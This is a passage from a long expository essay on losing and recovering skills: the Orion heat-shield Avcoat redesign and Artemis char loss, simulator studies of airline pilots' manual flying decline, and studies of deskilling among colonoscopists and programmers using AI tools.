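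Stewart, Koenig and Harris report in *Thermal Protection Systems Technology Transfer from Apollo and Space Shuttle* that the makers had to redevelop the injection guns from the Apollo process. According to NASA, Textron's technicians then filled about 330,000 cells one by one, X-rayed each one and machined the surface to shape, while an engineer checked every batch of the material. Sheridan (2014) reports in *Orion launch is trial by fire for Apollo-era heat shield* that the shield took eight months.

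The heat shield flew on an uncrewed test in December 2014 and performed within expectations. After decades without production, its makers had recovered the old process well enough to pass a flight test. But the test was easier than a return from the Moon. The capsule came in at about 80 per cent of the speed, and Stewart and colleagues expected the heat load on a lunar return to be about 50 per cent greater.

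### Changing it, and what happened next

NASA and Lockheed Martin, which builds Orion, then gave up the honeycomb. For the next shield they bonded separate blocks of Avcoat to the capsule's underside, much as shuttle technicians had bonded tiles. Stewart and colleagues, who worked for the two organisations, attribute the change to cost, schedule and ease of production. David reports that, according to Lockheed, fitting just under 200 ready-shaped blocks took a quarter of the time needed to fill the honeycomb cells. A Lockheed manager argues in Air & Space Magazine's *NASA’s Orion Heat Shield* that using existing materials more efficiently matters more than finding new ones.

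The first block shield flew around the Moon without a crew on Artemis I in late 2022. It came back with pieces of char missing in many places, which nobody had expected. The cabin had stayed at a comfortable temperature, and NASA said a crew would have been safe.

NASA published the cause in December 2024. Orion had used a "skip entry", in which the capsule extends its range by dipping into the atmosphere, rising out of it and then making its final descent. NASA found that heating decreased between the two dips, so char formed more slowly, but heat already inside the Avcoat kept producing gas. The Avcoat was not permeable enough to let the gas out, so pressure built up until the material cracked and pieces of char broke away.

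NASA had simulated the skip on the ground before the flight, but at much higher heating rates than Orion encountered. At those rates, a permeable char formed quickly and let the gas escape, so the shield passed and the fault went undetected.

The importance of permeability became clear only when investigators looked at the undamaged parts of the shield. Some patches of Avcoat were more permeable than the rest, and these had neither cracked nor lost char. Engineers had identified and recorded the patches before the flight but did not know what the measurement meant. The Space Review quotes Amit Kshatriya, a senior NASA official, calling permeability "essential".

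The shield for Artemis II had already been built from the same kind of blocks. NASA kept it and changed the flight path, replacing the full skip with a gentler entry. Marín reports that this cut the shield's time at high temperature from 20 minutes to 13. The change also reduced how far the capsule could fly to reach its landing site.

Four astronauts returned to Earth behind that shield on 10 April 2026. In October, after a detailed analysis, NASA (2026) confirmed that the shield had performed as expected. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports that it lost char in nine places, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and that NASA put both the cracking and the char loss at a tenth of the earlier level. NASA attributed the improvement to the shorter flight through the atmosphere.

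This result is good evidence for NASA's explanation, because the agency changed the heating, kept the same design, and got roughly the improvement it had predicted. It doesn't show that anyone can now make better Avcoat. Artemis III will be the first test of that, with blocks NASA has changed to make them more uniform and more consistently permeable.

### Lost know-how or a design change

The order of events suggests that forgotten skill did not cause the heat shield trouble on Artemis I, as it had with FOGBANK. The makers first relearned the Apollo process, flew a honeycomb shield made that way and found it satisfactory. They then chose a different construction because it was faster and cheaper. If forgotten skill had been the cause, the trouble should have appeared in the honeycomb shield.

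The opposing case is also reasonable. The people who changed the process did not know that permeability was critical, and perhaps someone who had spent ten years making Apollo shields would have asked how gas would escape from a solid block. Marín describes the blocks as apparently less permeable than the honeycomb version. If so, the old method had given the shield useful permeability that nobody had thought to specify, and the new method reduced it.

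But NASA has not traced the failure to a forgotten Apollo instruction, and Apollo's engineers may never have needed to know how permeable their shields were. No honeycomb shield flew the long skip that Artemis I flew, so the old construction might not have survived it. In 2014 a Textron director, an expert on the old process, told Sheridan that an advantage of the honeycomb was that it cured into a single piece, with no seams between tiles to worry about. The trouble on Artemis I eight years later came instead from gas trapped inside the blocks.

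The problem is therefore better described as a deliberate design change with an unforeseen effect that inadequate ground testing failed to catch. Another surprise on the same flight shows that new designs produce such effects anyway. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) reports unexpected melting in the bolts that hold the capsule to its service module. NASA responded with a small redesign and extra insulation.

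The distinction affects what an organisation should spend money on. Better interviews with Apollo veterans might have helped a little with Artemis I, but ground tests that matched the real heating would have helped much more. Anyone who recovers an old process and then improves it should assume that some of its seemingly incidental features were useful, and should test the new version across its full range of operating conditions.

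### What each source of recovery supplied

The later engine and heat shield teams started with drawings and written procedures, so they didn't have to reinvent the F-1's layout or the idea of filling a honeycomb with resin. The records were weakest on the reasons behind the designs and procedures, and on how the finished hardware differed from the drawings.

The taped interviews were an attempt to fill those gaps, and they may have succeeded. But they were meant for a restart of production that never happened, so nobody knows how many of a new welder's questions they would have answered. An organisation that relies on recordings of its own experts likewise can't know how much the recordings leave out until a newcomer has tried to work from them.

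Veterans can answer questions that no interviewer thought to ask. Some of Rocketdyne's original F-1 engineers advised on the gas-generator work four decades after the engine last flew. Orion's builders also benefited from people who had never stopped working. When the shuttle programme ended, its technicians moved to the new capsule and, according to Stewart and colleagues, could start installing thermal protection immediately, which saved the cost of training a new workforce. Skills still in use are easier to draw on than skills that have to be revived, so they can influence what people decide to build. The technicians' skill at bonding tiles must have made a shield of bonded blocks more attractive.

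Surviving parts supplied details missing from the documents. When Case and Betts opened their F-1, they found that a worker had started drilling an injector hole in the wrong place, then moved over and drilled it correctly. Rocketdyne had kept the part. Betts thought that a modern shop might throw away several pieces that Rocketdyne had accepted. Like Collins's baker, the original makers knew how imperfect their product could be and still be good enough. Examining an old engine reveals some of the flaws they accepted, but not the ones they rejected. Similarly, anyone can inspect a finished weld and see that it is excellent without learning how to make one. For the heat shield, the most useful surviving object was the damaged shield itself, from which NASA cut about 200 samples, including some from the patches that had not cracked.

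New instruments contributed the most new knowledge. The scanner picked up even the thin layer of soot that a 1960s test firing had left on the turbine blades. Computer models could simulate removing a baffle, which Apollo's designers could have tested only by risking another explosion. For Avcoat, NASA ran 121 tests in eight series and upgraded the facility that blasts samples with hot gas so that it could reproduce the milder heating of the real flight. At a laboratory in Berkeley, researchers have also used X-rays to watch heat-shield material break down. *X-Rays and AI Reveal How Spacecraft Heat Shields Burn in Real Time* (Tomaswick, 2026) explains that they could previously see the material only before and after it broke down.

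Using these instruments, the engineers learned things that the original makers had probably never known, so the instruments can do more than recover forgotten knowledge. But they only work when there is a physical object to examine. The engineers had an engine in storage and a shield that had come back from the Moon. A pilot's skill at landing by hand leaves no such object, so these instruments cannot recover it once the last pilots who have it are gone.

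## Measuring how trained people lose a skill: airline pilots

Flight simulators make it unusually easy to measure how well working pilots can still fly by hand. An experimenter can switch off the automation, give every pilot the same weather and the same fault, and record how far each one strays from the intended path. This is a withdrawal test, which measures how people perform without the automation they normally use. Airline pilots are good subjects for these tests because they all had to show that they could fly by hand to get their licences. If they now do it badly, they are more likely to have lost the skill than never to have learned it.

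### What the automation took over

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, dates the big change in cockpit automation to the late 1970s, when microprocessors allowed airlines to do without a flight engineer. In a modern airliner, an autopilot moves the controls and an autothrottle sets the engine power. When the pilot moves the controls instead, a flight director calculates and displays which way to steer. The crew enter the whole route into the flight management system before departure. The system then tracks the aircraft's position, calculates speeds and fuel, and starts each new leg automatically. Another system monitors the aircraft for faults and suggests how to respond.

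The automation therefore took over much of the thinking as well as the hand movements. Pilots who switch off both the autopilot and the flight director are flying on "raw data", meaning they read the basic instruments and decide for themselves how to move the controls. They get some practice because many airlines let them switch systems off occasionally, and procedures require them to check the computer's work as it runs. But Bainbridge thought people could not sustain this kind of monitoring.

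### Flying by hand and keeping track

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working airline pilots in a NASA Boeing 747-400 simulator to find out which parts of the skill survive, and published the results in 2014 as *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. All had practised raw-data flying thoroughly in their early training, but only two said they still did so even sometimes. None still practised navigating by radio beacons without the computer.

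The pilots' hand flying was mostly sound. An instrument landing system guides an aircraft to the runway with two radio beams, the localiser for left and right and the glide slope for up and down. On raw-data approaches, one pilot strayed completely off the localiser and two off the glide slope, but they quickly noticed and broke off the approach. The pilots were rustier in the busy minutes of a missed approach, when a crew gives up a landing and climbs away. In one of the two hand-flying conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets by more than 10 knots.

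They did much worse at navigating without the flight management computer. All but one could still tune a radio beacon and all but one could fly to it, so they still knew how the equipment worked. But they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven of the 16 misplaced the point where they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum permitted height. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

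The experimenters also introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the system that would have alerted pilots to them. When the pilot's altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots noticed something was wrong, but only 11 looked at the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned height. Nine correctly diagnosed a faulty heading indicator. In the last test, all the airspeed readings were false, and 15 pilots followed them until they got a warning that the aircraft was about to stall, meaning its wings would lose lift. Half the pilots got no more than two such warnings before they sorted out the problem, while the other half got between four and 13.

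About every two minutes during the normal flying, an experimenter had asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the computer flew it. The evidence is weak because the study had only 16 pilots, but if this explanation is right, pilots can keep some of the skill by supervising the automation attentively.

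A more basic limitation is that Casner and colleagues tested volunteers only once each and had no earlier scores for comparison. Their results show that the pilots navigated badly, but not that they had once done it well, and the navigation tasks may just have been harder than the hand flying. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) describes an experiment, reported in 1971, in which pilots went four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills survived surprisingly well if they had learned them thoroughly, but they got significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. This is better evidence of forgetting because the researchers trained people to a known standard and retested them after the gap, although these pilots had stopped flying altogether and airline pilots have not.

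### Recent practice and long experience

Ebbatson measured hand flying more finely, testing 66 pilots from a British low-fare airline in a Boeing 737 simulator. All of them had just passed their annual licence check. They flew with one engine shut down, in a crosswind, and without autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. The cloud was too low to land, so they all had to climb away on the remaining engine. An examiner judged 78 per cent of them to be flying at a desirable standard and the other 22 per cent to be tolerable but notably weaker.

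The number of approaches pilots had flown by hand in the previous month, from none to ten, predicted how steadily they held their airspeed. The correlation was 0.44 after allowing for total flying hours, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Total hours did not predict performance. Pilots with more hours on older, less automated aircraft tended to move the controls somewhat more gently, but they did not follow the flight path more accurately.

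Some of Ebbatson's results may be due to chance. He had some 74 measures of flying across the three parts of the exercise, and if he tested them all, about four would have looked significant by chance. Twelve were significant for recent practice, and six for long-term experience of manual aircraft. The measures overlap, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the effect of recent practice is real and that the effect of long experience may be mostly noise. Skill may also affect practice, because pilots partly choose how often they fly by hand, and those who are good at it may do it more.

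A German project gets round the problem of choice, at least in part. Short-haul pilots land often and long-haul pilots rarely, whatever they feel about hand flying. Haslbeck and Hoermann, in *Flying the Needles* (2016), compared 126 pilots whom an airline had picked at random from its short-haul and long-haul fleets. In the scenario, which Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, describe in more detail, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown. The pilots had to fly a raw-data approach to Munich in gusty wind, with cloud down to 270 feet. The four groups were as follows:

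| Group | Pilots | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school | Total flying hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 16.1 | 5.8 | 3,438 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 2.4 | 12.2 | 7,204 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 16.6 | 18.1 | 11,276 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 3.5 | 24.4 | 14,969 |

This design separates recent practice from time since training better than most. The short-haul captains, for example, had left flight school six years before the long-haul first officers but landed about seven times as often. Fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and the long-haul pilots were less accurate. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than years since flight school or hours flown.

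*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, an earlier paper from the same project by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. Cockpit displays show deviation from the two radio beams in dots, and the licensing standard allows one dot at most. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded that limit. The captains' largest drift above the glide slope averaged 0.80 dots, compared with 0.48 for the first officers. Most of the captains were therefore less accurate but still within the limit.

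The main weakness of the German results is that the long-haul pilots flew a simulated Airbus A340 and the short-haul pilots a much lighter A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but nobody can fully separate the effect of practice from that of the aircraft. In the comparison of 57 pilots, the first officers' latest simulator training had also reportedly included manual flying, while the captains' had focused on decision-making, which may have widened the gap.

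### How the findings fit together

Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-flying skill lasts, while Ebbatson and the German team concluded that it erodes. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because they measured different things. In the 747 study, Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot drifted to the end of the scale or 300 feet from an assigned altitude. Ebbatson and the German team recorded every small deviation, so a pilot whose flying has become less precise will do worse on their measures long before making an error that Casner would have counted.

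The 747 study was also too small to detect an effect of the size Ebbatson found. With 16 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, and Ebbatson's was 0.44. Casner found that recent practice made no significant difference to hand flying, but this result does not rule out a moderate effect.

Ebbatson designed his task to demand mental effort as well as manual control. He suspected that out-of-practice pilots let their airspeed wander because they had too little attention left for it. A pilot who has to think about holding the wings level has less time to notice the speed dropping. If he is right, some of what looks like fading motor skill is a loss of spare attention.

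*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) found no significant difference between pilots who flew large long-haul aircraft and those who flew smaller ones, after an examiner graded 30 American airline pilots on five raw-data manoeuvres. This doesn't fit the other findings, but the groups had only 12 and 18 pilots, and a five-point grade is much coarser than a recording of the flight path, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The German study is stronger evidence on this point.

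The studies suggest that pilots' manual control gets gradually less accurate without practice but usually stays good enough to fly the aircraft. Their ability to keep track of the flight and diagnose faults, however, can fail outright. A worker who can still do the manual part of a job may therefore seem readier to take over than they are, which matters to anyone relying on staff to step in.

### Two accidents

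Writers on lost flying skills nearly always cite Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214. In both cases the pilots handled the aircraft badly, but the official investigations also found many other problems, and the pilots may never have learned some of the skills they lacked.

Air France 447 was an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls rolled the aircraft too vigorously and pulled the nose up sharply, so it climbed, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic and all 228 people on board died.

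The co-pilot mishandled the controls, but the French investigators gave at least as much weight to the crew's failure to understand what was happening. Neither co-pilot connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and neither recognised the stall. The aircraft made the situation harder to understand. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed was too low for the computer to accept, and the flight director may have led the crew to think they were doing the right thing.

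The investigators also found that the co-pilots had never been trained to hand fly at high altitude, either to recover from a stall or to deal with unreliable airspeed. They had little chance to learn this at work, since autopilots normally fly the plane at that height. For this part of the job, the accident looks more like a failure to learn than skill fade. Casner's simulator pilots also followed false airspeed readings to the edge of a stall, but they at least responded to the warning, and 14 of the 16 lowered the nose when it first sounded.

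Asiana 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco in clear weather on 6 July 2013. Three of the 291 passengers died. *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, describes what happened. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot chose an autopilot mode that made it start to climb. He then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the engines back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode that no longer controlled the speed. None of the three pilots watching the instruments noticed, and the aircraft became too slow and too low to recover.

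The pilot had misunderstood how the autothrottle worked, and the NTSB partly blamed Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. Better flying could still have saved him, since he only had to notice the falling speed and add power. The NTSB described him in slides on the accident as experienced but lacking "critical flying skills". He was still training as a captain on the 777, and this was his first visual approach outside a simulator without a glide slope to follow. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot says landing was ‘very stressful’ before crash*, he told investigators that he had also lacked confidence with the aircraft's automation.

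Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The NTSB thought the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power if he had flown the 777 by hand more during training. But its formal list of contributing factors includes poor training in visual approaches, weak supervision and fatigue, not faded manual skill. The accident is good evidence that a crew can depend on automation they do not understand, but weaker evidence that the pilot lost a skill he once had.

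### The safety record

The best argument against worrying about this loss of skill is that flying became far safer while pilots did less of it by hand. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated that about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings on commercial flights in 1968–1977, and about one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a nearly fortyfold improvement. *Pilot Handling Skills* attributes part of the gain to automation, because a lighter workload leaves pilots more time to judge and decide.

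Automation accounts for only part of the improvement in airline safety, since engines, weather forecasts, collision warnings and training improved over the same decades. Even so, it would not make sense to go back to hand-flown airliners to protect pilots' skills. Safety can improve while a skill fades, provided that people need the skill less and less often.

The accidents that still happen show that pilots sometimes need manual flying skill. According to industry figures cited in Leonidov's *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (2025), loss of control in flight made up about 3 per cent of accidents in 2012–2016 but nearly a third of the fatal ones, with 949 deaths. Leonidov also counted 73 such events between 2010 and 2024. Reports on 41 of them mentioned poor manual flying, slow recognition of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs. This category includes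 pilots who were confused or surprised, and pilots who had never learned the right response, so the count doesn't show how often faded skill contributed.

Among airlines that fly automated aircraft, the useful comparison is between those whose pilots practise flying manually and those whose pilots do not. Accident rates are a poor way to compare them, because fatal accidents are now so rare that an airline could let its pilots' skills decline for years without having one.

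### Pilots who started with automation

All of these pilots had learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation. Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring result about hand control depended on this early mastery and might no longer hold if flight schools cut back on basic training. A later generation that never learned these basics well could do much worse.

The evidence on younger pilots is indirect but fairly encouraging. The German short-haul first officers, who belonged to the more accurate fleet, had left flight school less than six years earlier and had flown mostly the highly automated A320. In Ebbatson's sample, accuracy did not differ between pilots who had spent years on older aircraft and those who had spent almost their whole careers on automated ones. Gillen's long-haul pilots had more experience of older aircraft than his other pilots but did not fly better.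 Pilots who never flew manual airliners still seem able to fly well by hand if they get enough practice, and starting a career on such aircraft does not seem to give lasting protection against losing the skill.

These studies don't cleanly compare generations, because none of them matched older and younger pilots for recent practice and then tested both on navigation and fault-finding, the skills Casner found weakest. Ebbatson suggested following the same pilots as they moved from manual to automated aircraft, which would separate the effects of age, training and practice.

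He also described how the problem could get worse with each generation. The first pilots of automated airliners had flown older ones for years, and in a 1985 survey, 87 per cent of them said they flew by hand as much as possible. Later pilots may lack the confidence to fly by hand, and so never gain the experience that would make them confident. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured it yet.

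The risk that pilots will lose manual flying skills from one generation to the next is limited because the law, rather than each airline, sets the requirements for basic training. Everyone must learn to fly by hand before getting a licence, including people who will spend thirty years supervising computers. Few other occupations adopting automation have a similar rule.

### What regulators require

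The rules do much more to make pilots learn hand flying than to make them maintain the skill. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets licensing standards that its member states write into national law. According to Leonidov, writing in December 2025, the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), requires yearly proficiency checks, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires recurrent training and a check every 12 months. Since 2019, both have also required training in preventing and recovering from upsets, such as stalls. The American training includes hand-flown departures and arrivals in a simulator, and practice with unreliable airspeed readings.

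Leonidov points out that none of this requires pilots to practise manual flying between the yearly checks, and that examiners do not consistently assess it as a separate skill. American and European pilots need three take-offs and landings every 90 days to carry passengers, but they can leave the autopilot on for most of each approach.

For everyday flying, regulators mainly give advice. In 2013 EASA recommended manual flying exercises in recurrent training and hand flying on normal flights where conditions allow. The FAA issued similar guidance that year, and in 2017 it recommended that airlines allow and even encourage pilots to disconnect the autopilot whenever it is safe. After the San Francisco accident, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) urged Asiana to provide more manual flying in training and in normal service.

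Many airlines seem not to follow this advice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that many discourage or forbid manual flying in normal service. Pilots also fear the programmes that record every flight, because a slightly untidy approach by hand will show up in the data. Ebbatson noticed the same deterrent in 2009. He also knew of two large European low-cost airlines with opposite policies, one encouraging hand flying wherever possible and the other encouraging automation. The pilots he studied had flown an average of 25 flights and three manual approaches in the past month.

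Airlines are cautious about hand flying because an approach flown by hand with passengers aboard carries some risk, and crowded airports often design their routes for autopilots. Simulators avoid that risk, but Halldale's article describes them as forgiving, and they do not reproduce real traffic, fatigue or surprise very well.

### How to measure skill fade

Two methods from these studies can help test whether staff could still work without a machine. The first is to divide the job into parts and test each one. If Casner and colleagues had given each pilot a single mark for flying without automation, good hand control might have hidden the navigation failures. The second is to use measurements fine enough to show decline before it becomes dangerous. Ebbatson recorded how hard the pilots worked the controls as well as where the aircraft went, because a struggling pilot can hold a large airliner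 on course for a while by making many more corrections.

Testers should record how often each person has done the task unaided in recent weeks, because years of service are a poor guide to present skill. They should also select the participants instead of relying on volunteers. Haslbeck and Kirchner's team avoided relying on volunteers because they expected the more skilled pilots to sign up. Testing should take place before any refresher training. Ebbatson had to test his pilots just after their licence checks, which probably made them look better and more alike than they were.

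Measuring how fast people lose a skill requires testing them more than once. Leonidov tries to calculate how often pilots need practice by assuming that skill decays exponentially, so that after *t* months without practice a pilot retains a fraction e^(−λt) of it. He assumes that pilots lose 30 per cent of their mental skills in four months, which makes λ about 0.09 a month, and sets the acceptable minimum at 80 per cent. A pilot would then reach the minimum after two and a half months, or after five and a half if the four-month loss were 15 per cent. The answer depends almost entirely on the assumed rate, and Leonidov credits the 30 per cent to Casner and colleagues, who tested each pilot once and reported no such figure.

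The test should also include rare, unannounced events. Most flying is routine, and a routine exercise mainly shows whether a pilot can do the easy parts. In the 747 study, pilots who had at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline training did no better with the faults than those who had not. Casner and colleagues thought that airlines might be rehearsing the same few failures. An examiner who reuses last year's fault may therefore be testing whether pilots remember it.

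Finally, measuring a skill requires a test, because people can overestimate their own ability. All 30 of Gillen's pilots agreed, at least somewhat, that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach on raw data alone. The licensing standard was a grade of 4 out of 5, and their average grades ranged from 3.2 for take-offs to less than 2.4 for holding patterns. About four in five thought that their basic instrument skills had declined, but the pilots did not know that they had fallen below the standard.

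## Measuring what AI does to professionals and learners

A person working with an AI tool can produce excellent work while contributing almost nothing to it. In Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, says such people are "borrowing skills from the AI". To find out which skills people have without the tool, researchers have to take it away, as they did when they switched off the autopilot in the pilot studies. They have now run this test on doctors, programmers, schoolchildren and customer-support staff, with mixed results.

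### What a withdrawal test needs

If an AI assistant can do a task perfectly, everyone who copies its answer gets full marks, and you can't tell from the marks who could have done the task alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) set up almost exactly this situation in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They gave people fraction problems and an assistant that already had the solutions, so anyone could type "answer?" and copy the reply.

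As with the pilots, a single test cannot show a decline, so researchers need to test people before and after they get the tool. They also need a comparable group who never had the tool, because unaided work can change for other reasons. For example, doctors may start seeing different patients, and trainees get better with ordinary practice. An organisation that installs a tool without first testing its staff will have trouble measuring a decline later, because it has no record of what they could do before.

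The timing of the test also matters. When a tool is removed for only a day, performance may drop just because people who still have the skill have stopped paying attention. A drop that persists for months after the tool is removed probably means the skill itself has declined. Whether the loss lasts matters for what successors can learn, but few studies have run long enough to find out.

### Unassisted colonoscopies in Poland

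During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The standard measure of how well doctors find them is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI tools analyse the video during the examination and mark anything that looks like a polyp.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI colonoscopy tool in late 2021. The clinics were in a randomised trial that switched the tool on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The team compared 795 examinations from the three months or so before the tool arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after.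 All 19 doctors were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

The study's weakness is that other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the clinics with spare capacity. They took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many diagnostic examinations as before. Those patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The doctors may also have hurried, but the team had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Detection fell furthest at the two clinics that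 had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if their earlier figures were partly luck. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations.

The examinations with AI also give reason to doubt that the tool caused the whole six-point fall. With the tool on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which was better than their unassisted rate in the same months but worse than the 28.4 per cent before the tool arrived. If the tool does no harm while it is on, about half of the fall must have had some other cause, such as the change in patients. However, doctors who rely on the tool may search less carefully even when it is running. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. The gap between 28.4 and 25.3 per cent was also small enough to be chance.

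Many randomised trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without it. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if regular use of AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, those trials exaggerate the benefit buyers can expect, because the unassisted doctors in them were performing below their normal standard.

Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. The team suspects that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the tool. Such a lapse of attention could harm patients when the tool was off, but the doctors would still know what an adenoma looks like and could still teach a trainee to find one. The doctors found the more dangerous advanced adenomas as often after the tool arrived as before.

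Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable explanation in a letter also headed *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Doctors with a reliable tool may spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They describe this as harmless only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their own study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

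### Taking the tool away in Norway

The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Yuichi Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen doctors at three clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The team measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

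| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with over 1,000 past colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the tool, but the experienced ones did not. Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly from the first phase to the last. Once the team allowed for differences between doctors, the less experienced group kept almost none of its gain. The unadjusted figures, in which it seems to have kept more than half, are misleading because three of the seven doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and those three had found the fewest polyps at the start.

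The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off after doctors stop using AI. The studies also used different measures. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so they may mostly have missed small ones, which the Norwegian measure leaves out.

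The Norwegian trial is reasonably good evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors. Their odds of finding a polyp after the tool was withdrawn were between 0.76 and 1.12 times their odds before it was introduced. That range excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69, although the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap.

The result for less experienced doctors is harder to interpret because they were still learning. On average, 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and ordinary practice over that time might have improved their detection. Their detection rate could therefore have stayed flat even if the tool did some harm. Pedersen and colleagues see the same difficulty in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after a clinic introduced AI.

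*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI detection later performed better colonoscopies than doctors who trained conventionally. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because the study used past records of only six doctors, whose individual differences could easily explain the result.

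### Learning a new programming library

The Polish doctors had learned to find polyps long before AI could help them. To see whether AI stops people from learning a skill, researchers have to test beginners who have the tool from the start.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured how AI affects learning in 52 programmers. The programmers had 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a library for running several tasks at once in the programming language Python. None of them had used it before. Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of them a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone could search the web. Afterwards they all took a quiz on Trio without AI.

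Programmers with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent, according to Lenharo. Shen and Tamkin also report a 17 per cent gap, though their figure of 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 per cent. The effect is large, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it.

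The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a programmer needs most when checking an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without the assistant learned more because they made more mistakes, a median of three compared with one for those with it. Some of those mistakes came from misunderstanding Trio, and the programmers had to understand its concepts to fix them.

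Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found that the results depended heavily on how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
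| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began by asking questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as the group without it and took about as long. Those who handed over all the coding finished only about three and a half minutes faster than the group without the assistant. But these groups are tiny, and Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to them, so the programmers who asked about concepts may have already been more curious or capable.

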